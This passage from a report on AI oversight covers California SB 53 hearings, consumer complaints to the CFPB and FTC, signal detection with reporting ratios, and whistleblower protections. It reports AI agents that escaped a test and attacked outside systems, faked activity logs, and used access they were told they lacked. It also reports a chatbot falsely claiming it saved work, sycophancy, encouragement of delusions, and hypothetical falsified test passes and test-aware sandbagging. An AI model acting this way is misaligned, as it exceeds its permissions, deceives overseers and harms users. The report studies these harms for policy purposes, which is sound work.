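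The most informative exchanges concerned SB 53, under which developers send incident reports to the emergency services office through an online portal. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked Jonathan Snow, the office's deputy director for homeland security, whether any reports had arrived. Snow gave no number. Snow said the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic, but that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. That threshold depends largely on death, injury or very large damage. Snow had already acknowledged that the state knew about recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because the companies had chosen to disclose them.

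Bauer-Kahan had said earlier that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", and now suggested that the voluntary disclosures were probably more useful than anything the state would get under the law. The emergency services office later defended the threshold, telling Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law was not meant to require a report each time an AI company has a security incident.

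Anthropic's witness said that one of the models in the company's own incidents was not a frontier model, and asked whether the law should also cover less capable models. According to the California State Assembly's background paper, SB 53 covers developers whose models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, so a smaller model could fall outside the law however much damage it did.

The committees learned much less about the models. OpenAI's witness blamed a combination of a very persistent internal model, reduced safeguards during the test, and a channel that the agents had improvised to pass information between test runs. Anthropic's witness said that its model had been told it had no internet access, but had found that it did and used it to enter the systems of three organisations. The witness added that these organisations had names very similar to the examples in the test,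 and that the model believed it was still in the exercise. The members asked about outside advisers, software patches and Chinese competition, but nobody asked what was in the logs or how Anthropic knew what its model had believed. Later that month, outside investigators reported that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which no witness had mentioned.

The legislators could read SB 53 themselves, and the official who receives the reports appeared before them, but they depended on the companies for information about the models. Both companies chose to send security specialists, who deferred on policy questions. OpenAI's witness would not say whether the hack legally counted as a loss of control, but offered to follow up with the committee and said the company would publish a full post-mortem. Having such a promise on the public record is useful because legislators can later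 check whether the company kept it.

### What testimony can tell a regulator

Testimony is most useful for discovering kinds of harm that a regulator hadn't thought of. Complaint forms and incident-reporting laws define in advance what should be reported, but people giving testimony can raise other problems. When the White House asked about national AI policy, for example, some people wrote about artists' livelihoods. Comments can also bring new research to an agency early. Tran and colleagues found that 41.9% of the research articles cited in AI comments were preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed.

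Testimony is a bad guide to how common a harm is. If 95% of the individuals who write in are worried about copyright, copyright may be the biggest problem, or artists may be well organised and have been given a template. The agency doesn't know how many people had the same experience but didn't come forward. Testimony is not much better at establishing causes. An animator can show that they lost work, but usually can't show that a studio replaced it with AI output, let alone which company's model the studio used.

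Public testimony is close to useless for detecting subtle misbehaviour. If an AI agent records failed software tests as passes, for example, and the engineers believe the results, they have nothing to report at a listening session. The people who could report such misbehaviour are those who have studied the model or worked on it, and they are a tiny share of those who respond to an open invitation.

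The best argument for these sessions is that they can make the other channels work better. Someone who attends may learn that a harm has a name, that an agency deals with it, and that the official in charge seems to take it seriously. That person may file a complaint the next year or agree to be a witness. In the invented loan example, if a series of sessions raised the share of applicants with suspicions who report them from 10% to 20%, the regulator would get six usable reports instead of three. For the falsified tests, the same improvement would raise the average only from 0.25 reports to 0.5.

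This defence is plausible, but it depends on what happens after the session. Aaronson and Moreno thought consultations run this way were unlikely to build trust, having found that officials in all three countries did little to show they had used what people told them. People who take an afternoon off work to describe a harm, and then hear nothing, may reasonably decide not to file a complaint. Before participants leave, an agency could at least tell them where to file one, and it could later publish what it did about the problems they raised.

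## Complaints from the public

Someone who complains to a regulator usually names a company and wants something put right, so a complaint is narrower than testimony at a listening session but easier to count and act on. One of the largest collections of complaints belongs to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency that oversees lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus (companies that keep people's credit histories). It received about 6.6 million in 2025, according to its *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026).

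### The path of one complaint

Suppose the woman whose bank refused her a loan complains to the CFPB. She picks a product, such as a personal loan, and the issue that best describes her problem. She then explains what happened in her own words. The CFPB's annual report sorts complaints into fourteen kinds of product, from credit cards to payday loans, and none is AI. The bank's scoring model will probably appear in the record only if she mentions it in her explanation.

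The bureau usually forwards a complaint to the company within a day. In 2025 it sent 90% of complaints to companies, referred 3% to other regulators and found 7% not actionable. The bank has 15 days to reply, or 60 if it sends an interim explanation first, and it chooses which category to close the complaint under. Companies closed 86% of the personal loan complaints with only an explanation, paid money in 3% and offered another remedy, such as a corrected record, in 4%. So the woman will probably get a letter with the bank's account of why it refused her. The bureau checks whether companies' replies are complete, accurate and on time, but it doesn't verify what consumers allege, and nobody in this process tests the scoring model.

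Until recently, the public could also have read her story. The CFPB's *Disclosure of Consumer Complaint Narrative Data* (2015) allowed the bureau to publish a narrative if the consumer agreed and staff had removed personal details. In *The Federal Agency That’s Supposed to Protect Consumers Just Made Another Business-Friendly*, Jacobs (2026) describes how, as a data reporter, she repeatedly used these narratives to find wider problems. The bureau announced on 14 August 2026 that it would stop publishing them, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Ends Publication of Consumer Complaint Narratives and Data Visualizations* (2026).

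The CFPB argued that the narratives were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and that they needlessly harmed companies' reputations. The first three points are fair, but they apply to almost any tip, and investigators use tips to decide where to look. The consumer law group NCLC objected in *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* that the public had lost data it could use to hold companies accountable. The loss matters particularly for AI because the complaint form has no question about algorithms, so the narrative is where a consumer can mention one. Older narratives are still available in the bureau's online reading room, but outsiders cannot search new ones for the word "algorithm".

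The bureau shares complaints with other federal and state agencies, and it analyses the narratives itself to monitor risks and set priorities. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) are sceptical about how much this achieves. They knew of no enforcement or legislation that had come from analysing the database as a whole, and they think the system concentrates on resolving individual complaints. But they also cite several academic studies that found troubling patterns by analysing the complaints together.

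### Complaint channels for AI

The EU AI Office published two complaint tools in the summer of 2026, alongside an anonymous tool for whistleblowers. According to PPC Land, anyone can use the general complaint tool, but only for AI systems that the Office alone supervises. These are mainly systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A complaint about ChatGPT should qualify because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, and so should a complaint about Instagram's ranking system. Someone refused a loan by an AI system would have to complain to a national authority instead.

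The public also can't use the general tool to complain that a developer neglected its duties as the maker of a general-purpose model, such as assessing systemic risks or reporting serious incidents. The second tool covers those duties, but only downstream providers, the companies that build products on someone else's model, can use it. These companies are promising informants because they may see a model fail across thousands of customers. But a downstream provider has to sign the complaint and give reasons, and the developer can read the file when it defends itself. A company may not want to accuse a supplier its product depends on, and PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the tool.

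California's reporting portal for SB 53 is open to the public as well as to developers, and Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* promises confidentiality to both. The portal accepts two kinds of report. Only a developer can submit the first, which summarizes its own assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The second is a report of a critical safety incident, and the threshold is so high that, according to the state, OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face did not meet it. Ordinary users will rarely know of an incident that serious, so reports from the public will probably come mostly from security researchers and staff at companies that an AI agent has attacked.

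Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, proposes a much broader system for state attorneys general, who enforce consumer protection law. Consumers in all 50 states would report their experiences with AI through one online portal, possibly run by the attorneys general's national association. Frazier argues that a dedicated portal would be easier to find than an AI option on an existing form and would get reports to the right officials faster. Because the people who report may not resemble the general public, Frazier would ask for positive and neutral experiences as well as complaints. Staff would also check for fake submissions.

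Positive reports to an AI hotline would show officials a wider range of uses, but the reports still wouldn't be representative, because satisfied users have little reason to write and a company could encourage its fans to do so. A bigger problem is that people will use the hotline only if they already suspect AI was involved. A loan applicant who doesn't suspect it is more likely to use a general complaint form, so it may be more useful to ask on those forms whether an automated system was involved, with "don't know" as one of the answers.

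Without a hotline, attorneys general can learn of a problem very late. Several states began investigating the chatbot company Character.AI after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The investigation found potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law. Reports from other parents might have prompted it sooner, if those parents had known what chatbots were telling their children.

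### What people have reported about chatbots

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, also collects complaints. The news site Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain a year's complaints about ChatGPT, up to the summer of 2025, for its article *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. There were 93, at a time when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription or had paid a fake ChatGPT site. Others said bad advice had made a dog sick or led someone to burn their skin while cleaning a washing machine.

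The most serious complaints concerned mental health. In March 2025 a mother in Utah told the FTC that ChatGPT was advising her delusional son not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She went to the FTC after she couldn't find a phone number for OpenAI. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* includes hers among seven complaints to the FTC that chatbots had caused or worsened delusions and paranoia. Glover writes in *AI Psychosis* that the agency had reportedly received more than 200 complaints by January 2026.

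OpenAI's data suggest a much larger problem. In October 2025 the company estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania (Vaswani, *OpenAI Data Shows 560,000 ChatGPT Users Flag Signs of Psychosis Every Week*). Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, so this isn't a count of people it harmed. But if ChatGPT made only one in a hundred of them worse, that would be 5,600 people in a single week, compared with seven complaints.

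The complaints vary in quality as evidence, and Gizmodo couldn't verify them because the FTC had removed the names. In one, a self-described independent researcher reported that ChatGPT had admitted it was programmed to deceive users. This is weak evidence, because a chatbot can be led to confess to almost anything. In a more useful complaint, a user in Pennsylvania reported that ChatGPT had repeatedly told them it had saved their writing and contacted human support. It had done neither, and the user got back mostly blank documents, fragments and rewritten text. An AI agent that records a failed software test as a pass is doing something similar, but this user found out because they needed the files.

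The best-known case of users exposing a fault didn't involve a regulator. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them far too readily. Dai and colleagues recount that people posted examples online of it validating conspiracy theories or encouraging users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update by 29 April, about a week after releasing it.

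Dai and colleagues suggest that Twitter was a crude way to combine reports, because likes and reposts showed that many people had noticed the same fault. But sycophancy was unusually well suited to Twitter because it seemed to affect everyone and screenshots of it could be funny or alarming. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe mental health crises in which ChatGPT appeared to have encouraged "spiritual delusions". National magazines covered these stories, but when Dai and colleagues wrote their paper in June, OpenAI had published no comparable response. This problem was harder to fix, and the researchers speculate that individual stories were also less persuasive than thousands of posts about one fault.

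Many of the Reddit cases had gone on for weeks, so the late-April update could not fully explain them. Some FTC complaints also described problems from before the update. The Utah mother wrote in March, and a user in Washington described a distressing conversation on 11 April. The FTC therefore had a few early reports of a problem that withdrawing the update would not solve, but these were hard to distinguish from isolated misfortunes.

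### Who complains and why

Willingness to complain varies widely. In 2025 the CFPB received 517,731 complaints from Georgia and 1,393 from Vermont, which is about 22 times as many per person from Georgia. Even without complaints about credit reporting, which made up 88% of the national total, Georgia's rate was nearly eight times Vermont's. Georgians may have more trouble with lenders, but they may also be more likely to know about the bureau or to hire a firm that files complaints for them. A regulator that sent investigators where complaints were most common could easily neglect people who are harmed just as often but don't complain.

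People who don't realise that AI was involved don't complain about it either. This is a problem for New York City, which enforces its law on automated hiring tools mainly in response to complaints.

Publicity can change the number of complaints even when the amount of harm stays the same. *CFPB makes changes to complaint portal, citing abuse* (Berry, 2026) reports that the CFPB overhauled its portal in June 2026 after what the agency described as abuse by social media influencers and by credit repair firms, which charge people to dispute their credit records. News coverage can also prompt legitimate complaints. For example, a family that reads about chatbot delusions may recognise what happened to a relative months earlier and file a complaint. A burst of complaints after an article is therefore poor evidence that the harm is increasing.

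Duplicates and fakes are a growing problem. In 2025 companies returned about 469,800 complaints to the CFPB as suspected fraud and 302,200 as duplicates. These were the companies' own judgements, and a single credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns. The CFPB blames language models and AI agents for helping people flood the system. AI probably contributes, since complaints roughly doubled in 2024 and again in 2025. But complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be the whole explanation.

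An AI-written complaint can still be true. The one from the user in Washington has formal headings, refers to "containment ethics" and describes itself as testimony "from within the system itself". ChatGPT may well have drafted part of it, but the user may still have been in distress. People who rely heavily on a chatbot are especially likely to ask it to write their complaint, so a filter that deleted AI-written text could remove complaints from some of the people the agency most needs to hear from.

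An agency's efforts to stop false complaints can also discourage honest ones. The CFPB now tells people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before coming to it, and plans new identity checks. It has also proposed cutting its complaint-handling staff by 40% from the level at the start of 2025, according to WTOP's *Should you even bother making a complaint to the CFPB* (2026). In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues warn that overly broad or vague rules on what to report about AI can overwhelm the system with poor data. They would make reporting compulsory only for narrowly defined, severe events and keep it voluntary for lesser harms.

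Even a clean set of complaints wouldn't give a rate of harm. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) cites a Pew survey in which about half of American adults used chatbots, which is roughly 130 million people. Two hundred complaints would be fewer than two for every million users. That figure depends on both how often chatbots cause harm and how often people report it, and a regulator can't separate the two using the complaints alone.

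### Finding a signal without a denominator

Drug regulators have the same difficulty, because they receive reports of side effects without knowing exactly how many people took each drug. One of their standard tools is the proportional reporting ratio, which compares the mix of reports about one product with the mix for all the others:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)]

Here a is the number of reports about the product that mention a particular harm, and b is the number that don't. c and d are the same counts for all other products. In an invented example, a regulator has 2,400 complaints about chatbots and wants to know whether Chatbot X is unusually likely to encourage delusions.

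| | Mention delusions | Don't mention delusions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot X | 40 (a) | 360 (b) | 400 |
| All other chatbots | 50 (c) | 1,950 (d) | 2,000 |

Delusions appear in 10% of the complaints about X and 2.5% of the complaints about its competitors, so the ratio is 4. A simple count would have hidden this, because the other chatbots have more complaints about delusions in total. The regulator also doesn't need to know how many people use X. If X had ten times as many users, who had the same experiences and were just as likely to complain, it would get ten times as many complaints about delusions and ten times as many complaints overall, so the ratio would still be 4.

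The ratio is unreliable when there are few reports. If the regulator had only ten complaints about X and one mentioned delusions, the ratio would again be 4, but a single mistaken complaint could account for it. Analysts therefore usually look for a minimum number of reports as well as a high ratio, and test whether chance could explain the difference.

Even a high ratio based on many reports doesn't prove that X causes delusions. X might be marketed as a companion and attract more people who are already unwell. Publicity can also raise the ratio. If a newspaper story about X and delusions makes affected users three times as likely to complain, a rises from 40 to 120 and the ratio from 4 to 10, even though X has harmed nobody new.

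The ratio can rise even when the number of complaints about delusions stays the same. Suppose the company fixes its billing system, and other complaints about X fall from 360 to 160. Delusions then make up 20% of the complaints about X, and the ratio doubles to 8. The ratio can also stay low when a harm is widespread. A database that held only AI complaints, such as Frazier's hotline, would have no other kind of product for comparison, so if every chatbot encouraged delusions equally often, the ratio would be about 1 however much harm they did.

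Regulators can learn more by dividing the reports into groups. Dai and colleagues give an example from VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. Doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Later analysis of VAERS reports suggested that the extra risk was limited to younger men. Dai and colleagues argue that breaking the reports down by demographic group from the start could have shown this sooner.

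A regulator might divide chatbot complaints by the user's age or by model version. If the complaint form asked for the date of the conversation, the regulator could also compare the weeks before and after an update. But these comparisons require far more complaints than the FTC has received. Ninety-three in a year is fewer than two a week, too few to show whether an update such as the one to GPT-4o had changed anything.

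Dai and colleagues propose a system for this purpose, called aggregated individual reporting. People would report problems with one specified AI system, an administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. In 2025 they knew of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. A developer acting as administrator knows when it changed the model and can fix it, but may ignore what the reports show. An outside body can put pressure on the developer, but knows little beyond what people report. A regulator that can demand records could do better than either. If the ratio was high, it could ask the makers of Chatbot X for the chatbot's conversations about medication.

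### Harm that draws no complaints

Complaints work best when each victim loses a lot. If a pricing algorithm wrongly charged 50 people $100,000 each, most of them would complain. If it overcharged ten million people by 50 cents each, the total loss would be the same $5 million, but few of them would notice, and even fewer would spend half an hour filling out a complaint form.

People can sometimes uncover such harm by pooling their records, much as the video creators compared their experiences of YouTube. Dai and colleagues describe Fairfare, a project that collects pay data from rideshare drivers to calculate their average pay and check whether companies underpay them. The results helped drivers to organise and contributed to legislation. The method works even if individual drivers don't recognise an underpayment, but it needs a group of people who have the relevant records and are willing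 to share them.

Pooling could in principle expose falsified software tests too, if the companies that use an AI agent compared its reports with their own test logs. Complaints could not, because if an agent falsified tests for every customer and none of them noticed, no one would report it and the proportional reporting ratio would be zero, the same as for an agent that had never falsified a test.

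## Whistleblowers inside AI companies

An engineer at an AI company might notice that the company's agent falsifies its tests even if no customer does. Staff read the logs, run the safety tests and sit in the meetings where managers decide what to do about the results.

An insider can give a regulator test results that the company never published. They may also have emails warning a manager of a danger, which can prove that the company knew about it before releasing a model. They can also compare the company's public claims with its private records. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave internal research to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. She argued that the research contradicted what the company had told investors and the public.

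Insiders can also tell regulators which documents to request. The EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer, but a demand for "all safety tests" may produce thousands of pages and still miss the important test. An engineer at the company can tell the Office the name of that test, the week it was run and who kept the results.

### Letters, resignations and disclosures

In the best-known AI case, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, although refusing put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). William Saunders, who had resigned from OpenAI in February 2024, later told a US Senate hearing that the agreement also barred people from telling anyone they had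 signed it.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo, Saunders and 11 other current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them quiet and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because the risks they feared weren't illegal yet. Governments learned from the letter that some insiders were worried, but it contained no test result or internal document that an investigator could check. Regulators usually learn even less from a resignation.

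The Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC in July that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms. The complaint gave the SEC specific contracts to examine, but it did not concern anything a model had done.

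Sayidali and colleagues also describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of the executive objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it fired the executive for sex discrimination against a male employee, which the executive denies. As described, the executive raised these objections inside the company, so they would not have given a regulator any evidence.

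Whistleblowers may have made disclosures about the models themselves without the public knowing, because reports under SB 53, California's frontier AI law, are exempt from public records requests. The state's Attorney General has until January 2027 to produce the first anonymised summary of these reports.

### The route under SB 53

The whistleblower chapter of California's *SB 53* protects a "covered employee", meaning one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This should include a researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities, but probably not a colleague in billing who comes across the same results.

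The employee must have reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Lawful federal government activity doesn't count, so an engineer who fears a lawful military use of the model can't rely on this ground.

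Employees can also report that a developer has broken SB 53's own rules, which is often easier to show than a catastrophic risk. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An engineer who learns that the company skipped a test promised in its framework can report it without having to predict that anyone will die.

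The employee can take the information to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or a covered colleague who has the power to investigate. The list doesn't include journalists or the state's emergency services office, even though that office runs the portal for incident reports. An engineer who uses the portal to report a danger that breaks no law could go without the protection they would have had if they had called the Attorney General's hotline.

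Large developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about reports every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. Internal reporting could solve some problems without a regulator, but it also warns the company early that someone is unhappy.

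If the developer retaliates, the employee can ask a court for an order to stop it, and can recover legal fees if they win. In its guide *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the law firm Greenberg Traurig interprets the law as allowing damages too. The employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This requirement matters when the company gives an unrelated reason for the dismissal, as in the dispute over the OpenAI executive. But child safety is unlikely to meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, so the executive might not have been able to use these rules.

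SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower law in place for everyone else. That law protects employees who report violations of law, and the California Department of Industrial Relations lists reinstatement and lost wages among its remedies. The two laws together produce this pattern for reports to the Attorney General:

| Who reports | The developer broke SB 53 | Lawful conduct with a catastrophic risk | Lawful conduct with a smaller danger |
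|---|---|---|---|
| Employee responsible for safety risks | Protected | Protected | Not protected |
| Any other employee | Protected by the general law | Not protected | Not protected |
| Contractor | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 | Not protected by SB 53 |

### The late amendments

The whistleblower protections in earlier drafts of SB 53 would have covered every employee as well as contractors and board members. Lawmakers rewrote them between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the removal of contractors among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

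The San Francisco Public Press, which investigated the amendments, reported that contractors often outnumber employees in the AI industry. It found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and cover reports of hazards that break no law. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, and the privacy group Oakland Privacy backed early drafts but criticised the amended version. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy said that a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to show that a risk would cause enough damage.

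This criticism is partly right, because the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion excludes many dangers a regulator would want to hear about. But the law requires reasonable cause to believe in the danger, not proof of it. The Public Press also concludes that SB 53 mostly protects people only after harm has occurred, which seems to confuse two definitions. The law uses the term "critical safety incident" to determine which employees are covered, and most kinds of incident involve actual harm. But covered employees can report a catastrophic risk before anyone gets hurt.

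Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version, saying that if too many people had protection, more of them might use it unfairly against companies. Gandhi also said the sponsors took developers' worries about trade secrets seriously. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press he couldn't recall the details of the late changes. He called the law a bold step because it protects reports about practices that may be legal.

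SB 53 protects disclosures to government and inside the company, but not leaks to the press, and the reports are exempt from public records requests. This weakens the argument that whistleblower protections would expose trade secrets. The worry about too many reports is more reasonable, since an Attorney General's office with few AI specialists could struggle with hundreds of weak ones.

The earlier example of 50 engineers, each with a 1% chance of telling the regulator, shows how much the narrowing could reduce reporting. Suppose they know about a dangerous but lawful practice, and legal protection would raise each one's chance of reporting it to 5%. The chance that at least one reports it is about 40% if the law covers nobody, 51% if it covers only five of them, and 92% if it covers all 50. Most of the increase in this example comes from protecting the 45 engineers SB 53 would leave out.

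### The federal bills

No US federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers, but the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would if enacted. Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it with senators from both parties on 15 May 2025, and it went to the Senate's health and labour committee. LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, a tracker last updated in June 2026, shows no action since the referral.

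Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons tried another way in June 2026, proposing nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. The House passed its version by 216 to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to bring its own version to the floor failed by 50 to 46, according to POGO (2026), a group that monitors the US government. As of 18 September, the two chambers might negotiate a final text without a Senate floor debate, which would leave the amendment up to the negotiators. A separate discussion draft from June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also contains whistleblower protections.

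Grassley's bill covers violations of law and failures to respond to substantial dangers to public safety, public health or national security (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). The danger has to be "substantial and specific", but there is no minimum number of casualties. Under SB 53, an OpenAI engineer who had foreseen that a model might escape its test environment and attack another company, as happened at Hugging Face, would have needed reason to expect a disaster to qualify for protection. The federal bill would set a much lower threshold.

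The National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, says a worker who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and then go to federal court. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and workers could not waive them in an employment contract. The version in the defence bill would also cover contractors.

Sayidali and colleagues support the bills but think they help too late. The bills would make a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a whistleblower, which helps once a person has spoken. Someone still deciding whether to speak may not know that the agreement is unenforceable, or may not be able to afford a lawsuit to prove it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the GAO, Congress's audit office, which found that sweeping agreements discourage reporting even when they have no legal force.

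An SEC rule makes it an offence to use agreements that impede whistleblowing, even if they never silence anyone. The SEC brought a record number of cases under the rule in the 2024 fiscal year, and one ended in an $18 million penalty. SB 53 similarly bans contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected disclosures. But its civil penalties apply to its transparency and incident rules, not to this ban, so an employee would probably have to go to court to enforce it.

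Another gap is that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which received the complaints about ChatGPT and delusions, has no comprehensive programme to protect or reward whistleblowers. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced a bill in October to create one. An engineer who had seen how often a chatbot told users to stop their medication could give the FTC information that 200 complaints could not, including the total number of conversations.

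### The European route

The EU AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose models, or AI systems that the Office supervises, so contractors can use it. According to PPC Land, people reporting can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. If the Office doesn't understand a log file, for example, it can ask the sender to explain it, which it couldn't do with an anonymous letter.

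The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects whistleblowers from retaliation. Under the AI Act, the directive has applied to reports of breaches of the Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, trainees, job applicants and shareholders as well as employees, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true. They don't have to complain inside the company first. If an employer dismisses someone after a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. The directive protects people who go to the press only in limited cases, for example if the authorities have failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

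Unlike Grassley's bill, the directive protects reports of danger only when they involve a breach of law. This limit matters less than it would in the United States, because the AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that ignores a serious danger may therefore be breaking the law, and an engineer who reports the danger has a good claim to protection.

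The EU's whistleblower directive offers weaker protection to the many people who build frontier models in the United States, because it works through the national laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report but probably couldn't get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California, so anonymity may be the only protection the EU can offer.

### Paying informants

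SB 53 tries to make coming forward less risky but offers no reward for it. The best-known evidence on rewards comes from corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn from shareholder lawsuits, and traced who first exposed each one. Employees made 17% of the detections, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%.

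In 82% of the whistleblowing cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result.

Economists compared healthcare with other industries to study how money affects whistleblowing. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. These rewards are more often available in healthcare because the government pays for much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries.

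Rewards may plausibly explain much of this large difference, but healthcare differs in other ways too. A false invoice may be easier for a nurse or billing clerk to recognise than a misleading safety test is for an engineer. The study also includes only frauds that someone exposed, so it can't show what share of all frauds employees would reveal if paid.

The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2011. An informant whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In the 2024 fiscal year the SEC paid about $255 million to 47 people. It received nearly 25,000 tips, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Rewards evidently attract many tips, and an agency that offers rewards needs staff to sort through the tips it receives.

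AI whistleblowers can already use the SEC programme if a developer has misled investors, for instance about how safe its models are. The False Claims Act might also apply if a developer lied about its tests to a federal agency that was buying its model. Neither covers a danger that the company hasn't lied about.

A reward based on SB 53's penalties would be small by industry standards. Suppose an engineer holds $2 million in company shares, which is about what Kokotajlo put at risk. A 30% share of the $1 million maximum penalty would be worth $300,000. If the engineer sees a 50% chance that the report leads to the maximum penalty, the expected reward is $150,000. That would offset no more than a 7.5% chance of losing the shares, before counting the damage to the engineer's career.

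Company shares give a developer unusual power over its staff. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees of a private company can often sell their shares only when the company arranges a sale. They think it is unclear whether the federal bills would treat taking shares away as illegal retaliation, and suggest adding a sentence to make clear that it is. Even with protection against retaliation, an engineer with shares has an incentive to keep quiet, because they lose money if a report lowers the company's value.

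### Information that never reaches the regulator

The most serious information may reach only a few people. If only four people saw a test result, an anonymous report gives its sender little protection, because the company can guess who wrote it. A developer may have good security reasons to limit sensitive results to a few staff, but doing so also reduces the number of potential whistleblowers and makes each one easier to identify.

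Some of the people best placed to find a problem are academics and other outside researchers, who test models without pay, using access that the developer can withdraw. Researchers who need that access for their next project have a reason to be careful about what they report. Sayidali and colleagues note that the federal bills would not protect outside researchers, although the SEC has rewarded outsiders for years.

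A report can also fail because the person who receives it doesn't understand it. California's hotline takes calls about possible violations of any state or federal law, and the Attorney General refers them to whichever authority seems appropriate. Suppose an engineer reports that a model scored worse on a dangerous-capability test when it appeared to recognise the test. This may mean the model is more dangerous than its score suggests, but a call-taker without technical training could easily conclude that the low score was good news. Sending the logs with a plain explanation can help, but taking confidential files adds to the engineer's legal risk.

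Insiders can tell an agency only what they know, however good the agency's staff are. Some developers were late to discover the 2026 incidents involving their own agents, and their employees had nothing to disclose until then. In the invented example of the falsified software tests, engineers noticed 10 of the 1,000 false passes and attributed five to the agent. Strong legal protection and generous rewards might lead them to report all five, but the regulator would still not know about the other 995. If developers use AI models to read more of the logs, there will be fewer engineers who might come across such cases.

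## Audits required by law

An audit required by law can find a problem that no customer or engineer has noticed, because someone has to look for one. The findings depend on whether the auditor examines the company's documents, the outcomes of its system or the system itself.

Suppose an auditor visits the bank that uses a model to score loan applicants. In an audit of documents, the auditor reads the bank's policies, its contract with the software firm and the records of any tests it has run. The regulator needs people who can recognize a complete file, but it doesn't need programmers. However, this kind of audit can miss a bad model if the bank's paperwork is in good order.

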